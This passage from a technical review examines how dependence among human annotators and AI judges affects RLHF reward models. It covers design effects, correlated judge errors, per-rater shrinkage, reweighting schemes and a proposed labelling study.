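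Dependence has such a large effect here because every comparison involves the same contrast between two models. For most features in a reward model, random assignment of pairs would reduce the effect. The bias from pooling also looks modest here, since by the earlier approximation, variances of 0.22 to 0.58 would shrink a fitted gap by only 4 to 9 per cent. However, the fitted model captures only each reader's general leaning towards one kind of story and treats a reader's liking for a particular story as noise.

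Seven people are too few to estimate a variance precisely. If the true intraclass correlation were 0.10, an estimate from seven annotators with 20 labels each would have a standard error of about 0.08. The annotators were also students at one university, not an RLHF workforce. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk observed in September 2026 that nobody had directly measured the correlation among RLHF annotators, and this therefore remains true for people who share a vendor or working conditions.

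The number of annotators limits precision even in larger datasets. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, trained a reward model on 26,876 preference pairs from 1,391 PRISM participants, or about 19 pairs each. With an intraclass correlation of 0.10 and equal workloads, those labels would estimate a simple average about as precisely as 9,500 independent labels. At the same correlation, the labels in Anthropic's 2022 HH data, from about 115 crowdworkers, would be equivalent to at most 1,150 independent labels, however many each worker provided. Unequal workloads would lower both figures.

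Raj also measured how PRISM participants differ in their use of the 0–100 rating scale. Raj fitted a line for each of 1,394 people, who gave between 6 and 144 ratings each, to convert the shared reward model's score into that person's rating. The method pulls each line towards the population average, most strongly for people with few ratings. The typical error on ratings left out of the fit fell from 25.5 to 23.3 points, so lasting differences between people account for about a sixth of the variance that the shared model leaves unexplained. Most of the gain remained when Raj fitted the lines to earlier ratings and tested them on later ones.

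But most of these differences don't affect preference labels. Adjusting only for each person's average rating reduced the error by 7.5 per cent, compared with 8.6 per cent for the full method, and differences in generosity cancel when one person compares two responses. A person's slope can't change which response scores higher either, as long as it is positive. The adjusted and unadjusted scores therefore both predicted the preferred response 68.3 per cent of the time.

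Ratings can exaggerate dependence in other ways too. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three annotators rated the emojis that language models chose for a set of sentences. Annotators' general generosity accounted for 29.1 per cent of the random variance, and their reactions to particular sentences for another 22.9 per cent. Both cancel when the same annotator compares two models on the same sentence. The models were so close in quality that the remaining differences still affected their ranking. Removing one annotator changed the winning model in two of three cases, and Claude 3 Haiku's rank ranged from first to last.

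### Countries and other groups

Raj checked whether age, gender, region, education, political orientation or fluency in English predicted how people used the scale. After a correction for multiple tests, only gender did, and it explained 1.8 per cent of the variation in average ratings. With 1,394 people, the test would very probably have detected a regional difference that explained 3 per cent or more. This fits the PluriHarms result that demographic traits explained 2.3 per cent of the variance in Americans' harm ratings.

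Neither result measures cultural differences in preference labels, because both come from ratings of single items. PRISM has participants from 75 countries, but they wrote their own prompts, so the dataset is poorly suited to finding such differences. Community Alignment has representative samples in several languages and would allow a cleaner comparison wherever people in different countries judged the same responses.

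Even a small share of variance can matter when a cluster is very large. Lee calculates that detecting a 55 per cent win rate takes 1,051 independent votes, or 1,174 if all the votes belong to a single cluster with a correlation of 0.0001. With a correlation of 0.001, no number of votes is enough, because the effective sample size can't exceed 1,000. A lab's votes all belong to a single cluster if it hires annotators in only one country but wants to know what people worldwide prefer. A regional share of variance of 1 per cent, which Raj's test could easily have missed, would then limit the effective sample size to 100.

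### AI judges

Developers increasingly use language models as judges in place of human annotators. Dependence among AI judges is easier to measure, since every judge can label every item. The usual calculation has four steps:

1. Choose items with a reference answer.
2. For each judge, record a 1 for every item on which it disagrees with the reference and a 0 for every other item.
3. Compute the correlation between these lists for every two judges.
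4. Average the correlations and put the result into the design-effect formula, with the number of judges as the cluster size.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this to nine models from seven developers. On each of 1,000 items, the models judged how one sentence relates to another, for example whether the first follows from the second or contradicts it. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority answer of 100 people. The average error correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single judge. Hard items would cause some correlation by themselves, but they explain little of the 0.39. When Kohli shuffled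 each judge's errors among items of similar difficulty for people, the correlation fell to 0.06.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) created ten judges by giving five open-weight models two prompts each, and also tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) combined seven models with three prompts to check whether product descriptions support stated attributes such as colour.

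| Study | Judges | Items | Average error correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 | sentence relations | 0.39 | 2.18 |
| Kohli | 9 | RewardBench preferences | 0.44 | 1.99 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 10 open-weight | RewardBench 2 preferences | 0.21 | 3.51 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 3 frontier | RewardBench 2 preferences | 0.56 | 1.41 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 3 frontier | safety preferences | 0.60 | 1.37 |
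| Scarinci and colleagues | 21 | product attributes | 0.36 | 2.6 |

These numbers are per item. If nine judges with Kohli's error correlation label 10,000 pairs, their 90,000 labels are worth about 21,800 independent ones. Adding judges could never raise that total above about 25,600, but labeling more pairs could.

Asking the same model again adds even less information. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings from one model were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings. For one model whose ratings were highly correlated, going from ten ratings to twenty raised the equivalent number of independent ratings from 1.116 to 1.123.

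A panel with few effective votes can still be accurate. Hossain and colleagues' three frontier judges were worth only 1.41 independent judges, but their majority vote was right on 93.3 per cent of pairs. A mixed panel of eleven frontier and open-weight judges was worth 3.83 independent judges, but its majority was right on only 91.5 per cent. The reliability of unanimous verdicts also varies by task. Kohli's nine judges were wrong on 9 per cent of the items on which they all agreed. An expert checked 100 of the items on which Scarinci and colleagues' 21 judges agreed and found none that needed correcting.

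### Errors compared with what?

Faulty reference answers can make judges' errors look correlated even when their real mistakes are independent. When the reference is wrong, every judge who answers correctly is marked wrong. Suppose 4 per cent of references are wrong and each judge agrees with the reference 92 per cent of the time, as the three frontier judges did on RewardBench 2. If their real mistakes were independent, the measured error correlation would still be 0.43, most of the reported 0.56. Under the same assumption, the correlation between frontier and open-weight judges would be about 0.1, close to the 0.07 that Hossain and colleagues measured.

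Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of faulty references by reversing up to 10 per cent of them at random, which raised the correlation only from 0.208 to 0.226. But they used the open-weight judges, whose own frequent mistakes hide the effect. The calculation shows only that the error correlation of highly accurate judges means little unless the references are very accurate. It doesn't show that 4 per cent of the references are wrong.

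Reference answers can also hide shared errors. Kohli avoided RewardBench 2 because language models supplied them for several of its categories. If those models and the judges make the same mistake, their shared answer counts as correct.

It is often unclear what the correct reference for a preference would be. For faulty references alone to produce the frontier judges' correlation of 0.60 on the safety preferences, about 24 per cent of the references would have to be wrong. That would be a lot of mistakes, but other people could plausibly have chosen differently on that many pairs. A majority vote doesn't solve this, because if 55 per cent of people prefer response A, a panel of seven will still choose B 39 per cent of the time. A larger panel makes this less likely, but any error that most people share then becomes part of the reference.

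Kohli estimates that ten human labels are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, about twice the figure for the AI panel, but two features of the method weaken this comparison. Kohli draws the ten labels from the same 100 labels whose majority defines the right answer, so a mistake that most people make can't count as an error. Kohli also draws each label independently, which leaves out any habit that an annotator carries from one item to the next.

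Agreement rates can be calculated without reference labels, but they don't show whether annotators make the same errors. In *TaP* (2025), human annotators agreed on nearly 80 per cent of 300 preference pairs, and language models agreed with each other on over 90 per cent. Leaving ties aside, two annotators whose errors are independent will agree on about 80 per cent of pairs if each is right 89 per cent of the time, and on just over 90 per cent if each is right 95 per cent of the time.

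The story study gives clearer evidence that AI judges share a preference that people don't. A panel of AI judges scored the reasoning model's story higher in 59 of the 60 pairs, while the students gave its stories only 55 per cent of their votes. All five versions of the judge had the same preference, although three used the same underlying model.

Human labels could pick up such leanings if annotators consult chatbots. Suppose 30 per cent of the votes on every pair copy one chatbot's answer, and the rest are independent and evenly split. The correlation between two annotators' votes on the same pair would be only 0.3², or 0.09. But if the chatbot almost always favours the reasoning model, that model's share of the votes would rise from 50 to 65 per cent, so a weak correlation between annotators can accompany a large bias. In the story study, the students' agreement on overall preference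 was only 0.038 above chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. If copying from a single chatbot was spread evenly across the students, it can explain at most about a fifth of their votes.

### A study that would measure the size

One crossed study could measure most of these quantities together. Annotators from many countries would label pairs from a common pool, with the order of the responses randomised, and would see some pairs twice. The log-odds that annotator a, from country g, picks response A in pair i would be

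q(i) + c(g, i) + t(a, i) + b(a).

Here q is the average preference for A, c is the country's deviation from it, t is the annotator's own deviation, and b is a habit such as picking the response on the left. Randomizing the order of the responses separates b from the preferences. Having several annotators from each country label the same pair separates c from t, and repeated labels from the same annotator separate t from momentary noise. Existing data contain few repeats, so Ghafouri and colleagues had to rely on PRISM users who happened to rate the same reply more than once.

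The number of countries matters most for estimating the variance of c. Even with unlimited labels from each country, the standard error of the estimated variance is about 47 per cent of the variance with ten countries and about 26 per cent with thirty. A reasonable design would have 20 annotators in each of 30 countries. Each annotator would label 50 pairs from a pool of 500 and repeat ten of them a week later. That makes 36,000 labels, about a third more than the number of PRISM pairs in Raj's study. Each pair would get 60 first-time labels, or two per country on average.

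A lab could then work out how to spend a labelling budget. *Two Emojis of Difference* does this for its ratings with a "decision study", which divides each source of variance by the number of units over which it averages out. For a nearly even pair, with C countries and N annotators per country who each label it once, the variance of the estimated preference is roughly

var(c)/C + var(t)/(C·N) + 4/(C·N),

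where the 4 comes from the randomness of a single choice. Suppose var(c) is 0.1 and var(t) is 0.4. A hundred annotators from one country give a variance of 0.144, and no number of extra annotators from that country can bring it below 0.1. Ten annotators from each of ten countries give 0.054.

The average preference q would still include any error that people in every country share. A lab could measure the factual part of that error by adding the earlier experiment with notes on the facts to the same study.

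## Which corrections carry over to training pipelines

Econometricians built their tools to model people choosing among a few familiar options, such as buses and cars, with utility depending on perhaps a dozen recorded attributes. Reward modelling differs from this setting in several ways, and each difference makes some of the corrections unusable.

A reward model has billions of adjustable weights. Mixed logit can't give all of them a distribution across people, so a lab has to pick a few features whose weights may vary. The sandwich formula is also hard to justify, because it assumes that the features φ are fixed and that the fit has reached its maximum, while labs usually update the whole network and stop after a few passes through the data. Labs could instead refit the model on random resamples of whole annotators, but each resample requires a full training run.

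Most prompts appear only once, with a single label. This rules out corrections that depend on how people split on a given pair, such as prompt effects. It also rules out the method from the car market, which starts from the log of each product's market share. With one label, the share is 0 or 1, so the log-odds are infinite.

Many datasets don't record who gave which label. Raj notes that the publishers of HelpSteer2, a widely used set of rated responses, did not release annotator identities. Without these identities, a lab can't cluster standard errors by annotator, draw tastes once per person or estimate an intercept for each person. The sign estimator, best-of-three labels and response times can still work, since they don't need labels linked to individual annotators.

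Sometimes a lab knows its annotators but has very few of them. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a team of fewer than 20 people, including some of the paper's authors, who produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 4,000 labels or more per person. That is plenty for learning each person's tastes, but the team is too small for a reliable clustered standard error or for estimating how tastes vary in the population. The resulting reward models still did very well, and an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 290,000 curated pairs beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. But most reward-model benchmarks test whether a model gives a higher score to the answer their designers count as correct, so a good benchmark result doesn't show whose tastes the reward reflects.

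The last difference is that optimisation moves the policy away from the data. A clustered standard error or a reweighted average describes the responses that annotators saw, whereas optimisation pushes the policy towards responses that score higher than those. Economists also forecast demand for products that don't exist yet, but nobody designs those products by searching for the forecast's largest error. Liu and colleagues add that labs collect preference data adaptively. If the same people label responses from a policy that their earlier labels shaped, their past errors influence which pairs they see next. This undermines the argument that random assignment makes annotator clusters harmless.

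### Shrinking each annotator towards the average

Raj's method of pulling each PRISM rater's fitted line towards the population average is called PEBS (per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage). It applies a standard econometric tool after the reward model is complete, and one formula sets how far the line's offset and slope each move. Suppose one person's ratings alone give an estimate with sampling variance V, and the true values vary across people with variance τ². PEBS uses

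ω · (own estimate) + (1 − ω) · (population average), with ω = τ²/(τ² + V).

The expected squared error of this blend is ω²V + (1 − ω)²τ². The first term is sampling noise, and the second comes from ignoring part of the person's real difference from the average. Setting the derivative with respect to ω to zero gives the formula.

Raj estimates a variance of 115.7 for the offsets and a residual standard deviation of 23.5 points for single ratings, so V is about 552/n for a person with n ratings. The weight on a person's own offset is therefore 0.51 with five ratings and 0.81 with 20. Shrinkage did better than fitting one line to everyone once people had at least five ratings, but worse at around three. Fitting each person separately without shrinkage did not match the single line until people had 20 ratings.

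The gain in predicting ratings is fairly robust. Raj found that the method reduced error by 8.6 per cent on PRISM and by 9.7 per cent on the harm ratings in PluriHarms. The PRISM gain fell to 5.9 per cent when the test left out whole conversations instead of random ratings. The method made predictions worse for 28 per cent of raters. People with few ratings and unusual habits are most at risk, because shrinkage treats much of what is unusual about them as noise.

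On MultiPref, where annotators express preferences on a five-point scale, PEBS produced a gain of only 0.5 per cent, compared with the 18 per cent the formula predicted. Raj attributes the shortfall to ratings that violate the assumption of normal errors. In another test, PEBS more than doubled the error for reward models built on Llama-3-8B and Yi-1.5-34B, but that test treated five quality scores as if they were five raters, so it has little bearing on human annotators.

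PEBS leaves each person's ranking of responses unchanged, but it might still improve a policy. Raj reports one small experiment with proximal policy optimisation, in which training on the uncorrected reward collapsed at KL values of 1 and above, while training on the corrected reward did not. The optimal policy depends on exp(r/λ), so multiplying r by a person's slope has the same effect as dividing λ by it, and adding an offset has no effect. A smaller slope therefore keeps the policy closer to the reference model, and a larger λ might have prevented the collapse without any information about annotators.

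Raj also relabelled preference pairs with the corrected reward and trained new policies on them, which raised accuracy on unseen users by 8.8 points for one model and 12.9 for another. But if relabelling only decides which response is preferred, the uncorrected reward would have produced the same labels for all but one of the 1,394 raters. The improvement would then come from replacing noisy human labels with a model's predictions.

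### Letting consistency vary

In *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, Liu, Lu and Sun (2025) multiply the reward difference by a reliability parameter, here written κ, that depends on an annotator's recorded traits, such as age, education and experience with language models. Their algorithm alternately improves the reward and κ, holding the other fixed. The model needs these traits but no annotator identifiers. However, it assumes that everyone ranks the responses in the same order as long as κ is positive.

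The researchers fitted the model to 42,306 PRISM pairs, using fixed features from a small language model. Being aged 55 to 64 raised κ by 0.28 relative to the baseline group. Fluent English raised it by 0.009, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.004 to 0.014. These intervals assume independent labels, but each annotator contributed about 23 training pairs. People of the same age differ in consistency, and the labels of someone unusually consistent for their age all shift the estimate in the same direction. If these shifts had a correlation of 0.1 within each annotator, the intervals should be about 1.8 times as wide, and the one for fluent English would reach almost to zero.

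A second problem works in the opposite direction. Liu, Lu and Sun calculate the interval for the difference between two rewards by adding their variances, on the grounds that different models wrote the responses. But both rewards use the same estimated weights, so their errors are correlated and partly cancel in the difference. Adding the variances ignores this, so the interval for two similar responses can be far too wide. When the researchers compared the models Zephyr and Dolly on 805 prompts and counted unclear differences as ties, Zephyr's wins exceeded its losses by only six.

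They then used the intervals to choose among several sampled responses, picking the one with the highest lower bound instead of the highest estimate. A separate "gold" reward model gave the cautious choice a higher score in 17 of 20 comparisons. For the simplest version, the gain was between 0.7 and 2.2 per cent. Cautious selection still led to overoptimisation. As the number of responses rose from 40 to 128, the gold score fell from 295 to 244 with ordinary selection and from 300 to 250 with cautious selection. Both methods used the same model of annotators, so the experiment doesn't test whether modelling their consistency helped.

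Recorded traits may be too weak for this approach. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* tests whether demographic, psychological and behavioural traits predict how inconsistent an annotator is. In both PRISM and PluriHarms, adding the traits explained almost none of the variation. This is compatible with finding that traits have a statistically significant effect, because with enough labels even a tiny effect is significant.

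### Strength, groups and new annotators

In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) try to learn how strong each preference is. Their method sorts comparisons by a signal of strength, such as response time, and trains the reward model to give larger reward differences to the stronger preferences. It can sort each annotator's comparisons separately, so a fast reader's times are never compared with a slow reader's. In simulations where annotators differed in speed, sorting separately let the method match the pooled logit with 61 to 83 per cent of the data. Sorting all annotators' comparisons together gave only a slight improvement.

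Sorting by annotator didn't help on real labels from MultiPref, which has 227 annotators and four labels per comparison. The version that used response times did poorly, perhaps because annotators also had to fill in explanations during the timed period. The version that used each annotator's own statement of preference strength gained 0.6 points on the RewardBench 2 benchmark, well within chance. The successful version gained 3.0 points using agreement among the four annotators, without regard to who they were.

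Annotator agreement is a risky measure of preference strength. If every annotator misses the invented legal clause, the method would increase the reward for the worse email. It would also shrink the reward difference when people are divided, as the pooled logit does.

Another option is to sort annotators into groups and train a reward model for each, much as economists do with latent classes. In *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026) split 21 annotators who had labelled summaries of Reddit posts into two groups. The group models predicted 53.2 and 52.7 per cent of choices correctly, compared with 52.1 per cent for a single model trained on all the annotators. All three accuracies are so close to chance that the comparison is weak evidence about whether grouping helps.

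Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, want a model to learn a new annotator's tastes from a few examples, without retraining. They prove that a simple transformer can't do this correctly for every annotator from choices alone. The transformer averages a person's choices and applies a fixed linear formula, but that average levels off as tastes get stronger, so no single linear formula can recover both weak and strong tastes. An ordinary logit fitted to one person's choices would recover their tastes, given enough varied comparisons, so Sun, Xu and Wei overstate their result when they call adaptation from binary labels impossible in general.

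In theory, adding response times to the examples removes the bias. In simulations, it raised a GPT-2 model's accuracy for unfamiliar annotators from 69 to 88 per cent but lowered it for familiar types from 93 to 91 per cent. On real data from 42 people choosing between pairs of foods, accuracy rose from 63 to 71 per cent with 16 examples from each new person. The participants did not read passages of text, so the experiment does not show whether response times would help with language-model responses.

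A lab can also supplement comparisons with yes-or-no labels, as *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) does. Each response gets two labels, which record whether it is better than each of two fixed standards. If utilities are normally distributed across people, the shares answering yes determine both the mean and the spread. For example, if 84 per cent of people put a response above 0 and 50 per cent put it above 1, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is about 1. The method beat competing methods on four datasets with divided preferences, including after policy training. However, judging responses one at a time brings back differences in annotators' generosity, which comparisons would have cancelled.

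### Reweighting people and responses

If some groups are over-represented among annotators, a lab can give their labels less weight. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) used the kind of lottery that selects citizens' assemblies to match the population. Their "hard" version drew one panel of 145 from 1,394 PRISM participants, matched to American adults on seven traits, and discarded everyone else's labels. The "soft" version kept everyone and weighted each person's labels by their chance of selection.

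GPT-5.2 judged the trained models' answers to 3,000 questions against 75 principles that about 1,000 Americans helped write. The hard version beat a model trained on all labels 61.8 per cent of the time, and the soft version beat it 52.0 per cent of the time.

Representativeness does not easily explain that gap. Sana and colleagues prove that the soft training objective equals the average of the hard objective over all possible panels, so a typical panel should have no obvious advantage over the soft weights. Its average tastes are also about three times less precise than those of the full group. This panel may have done better by chance. The hard version was also trained on each of its 5,737 pairs about 20 times, compared with twice for the full dataset. Shortening the training to equalise the size of the changes to the model did not change the order of the results, but comparing many panels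 with random groups of the same size would be a better test.

The cause of the soft version's small gain is also unclear, because this version both matched the population and gave prolific annotators no more influence than others with the same traits. Only 56 of the 145 panel members came from PRISM's American sample, so the panel matched Americans' age and religion more closely than their nationality.

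Near-duplicate responses also need weights, because the pooled logit's ranking depends on how many copies of each response are in the data. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) weight each response by how much of the space of possible responses is closer to it than to any other response in the data, so copies share a single response's weight. The paper proves that adding a close enough copy hardly changes the weighted reward if people's utilities change smoothly with the features.

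That condition is a weak point, since replacing Zuma with Ramaphosa barely moves an embedding but turns a wrong answer into a right one. The theory also assumes many comparisons of every pair. In the paper's one experiment, GPT-4o-mini wrote descriptions of Paris and simulated three kinds of annotator. Adding near-copies changed the standard fit's top-ranked topic from romance to art but hardly changed the weighted fit. Procaccia and colleagues don't claim to know how often such copies distort real datasets.

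### How to spend 10,000 labels

A lab chooses its annotators before training starts, and that choice may matter more than any of these methods. Suppose the lab can afford 10,000 labels and the intraclass correlation ρ is 0.02. With 20 annotators giving 500 labels each, the design effect for a simple average is 1 + 499 × 0.02 = 10.98, so the average is as precise as one from 911 independent labels. With 500 annotators giving 20 labels each, the design effect is 1.38, equivalent to about 7,250 independent labels.

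The price is that the lab learns less about each person. The PEBS formula shows how much less. If single labels have variance 1, annotators' true averages vary with variance ρ, and an average of m labels has sampling variance (1 − ρ)/m. The weight on a person's own average is therefore

ω = mρ / [1 + (m − 1)ρ],

which is 0.91 with 500 labels and 0.29 with 20. The share of the labels that survives clustering is almost exactly 1 − ω. With a fixed budget, anything that makes individual tastes clearer makes the population's average less precise.

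*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out that the best way to allocate labels depends on the objective. A mixed logit estimates the spread of tastes, which doesn't require knowing any one person well. For 10,000 labels, the standard error of ρ is about 0.0070 with 20 annotators and 0.0044 with 500. It is lowest, at 0.0039, with about 200 annotators who give 50 labels each. Only a lab that wants personal reward models has a strong reason to prefer 20 annotators.

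An overlap design can serve both aims:

- 400 annotators give 15 labels each. Five are on pairs from a shared pool of 100, and ten are on new pairs.
- 20 annotators give 200 labels each. They label all 100 shared pairs, repeat 20 of them a week later, and label 80 new pairs.

Each shared pair gets 20 labels from the large group and 20 from the small one, which shows how much people disagree and whether the small group is typical. The repeats separate lasting tastes from momentary noise. The small group's long records show how tastes for different features are correlated, and these estimates can help interpret the large group's short records. The remaining 5,600 labels are on pairs that appear once, so the reward model is still trained on a wide range of prompts.

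If we count only dependence within annotators, these labels carry as much information as about 5,500 independent ones, provided the lab weights them well. The ordinary pooled fit would reduce that to about 3,600, because it counts each label equally and so gives the 20 prolific annotators 40 per cent of the influence. The best weights for a simple average give a label from a prolific annotator about a quarter of the weight of a label from the larger group.

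### Where each correction stands

| Source of dependence | Effect on the reward | Correction | Data required | Evidence on language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few annotators, many labels each | Less precision than the label count suggests | More annotators; clustered standard errors | Annotator identifiers | Strong for comparing models; no direct test on policies |
| Different tastes | Strong preferences count too little | Mixed logit with one draw per annotator | Linked labels | Little; MixDPO makes a new draw for each label |
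| Different tastes, anonymous labels | As above | Sign estimator | Symmetric tastes | Mostly simulated annotators |
| Correlated utilities | Gaps between responses remain uncertain | Best-of-three labels, response times or fixed standards | Extra information from annotators | Weak for the first two; promising for fixed standards |
| Personal use of a rating scale | Distorted ratings | PEBS | Five or more ratings per person | Good for predicting ratings; weak for policies |
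| Unrepresentative annotators | Some groups' tastes count too much | Population weights | Traits and population figures | One study, with an AI judge |
| Near-duplicate responses | Reward depends on the number of copies | Clone-robust weights | Embeddings that track utility | One prompt with simulated annotators |
| Shared errors | Mistakes look like preferences | Validation samples or experiments with instruments | Trusted labels, or conditions assigned at random | Mostly planted biases |

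Few of these studies train a policy, and those that do usually use an AI judge or another reward model to evaluate it. To find out which corrections transfer, a lab could collect one set of labels with the overlap design and fit separate reward models to it, one with the pooled logit and one with each correction. It would then optimise a policy against each reward model and ask people who did none of the labelling to judge the results.

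To make the comparison fair, the lab should tune λ so that every policy ends up equally far from the reference model. Otherwise, a correction could look better just because it shrinks the reward. The lab should also refit the annotator-aware models after shuffling the annotator identifiers. A method that does equally well with shuffled identifiers isn't benefiting from information about annotators. Repeating the comparison with different subsets of annotators would show whether the result depends on one particular group.

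The number of judges needed is manageable. Detecting a 55 per cent win rate takes about 1,050 independent judgements. If each person makes ten judgements and the intraclass correlation is 0.1, in line with the study of short stories, the lab needs about 2,000 judgements from 200 people for each pair of policies.

Win rates would favour whatever pleases a majority, so a correction that protects a minority with strong objections could have a lower win rate even if it raises average utility. The judges would therefore also have to indicate how much better one response is, for example by choosing between the worse response with a small payment and the better one without. Half of the judges should see a note on the relevant facts, because new judges can share the original annotators' misconceptions.
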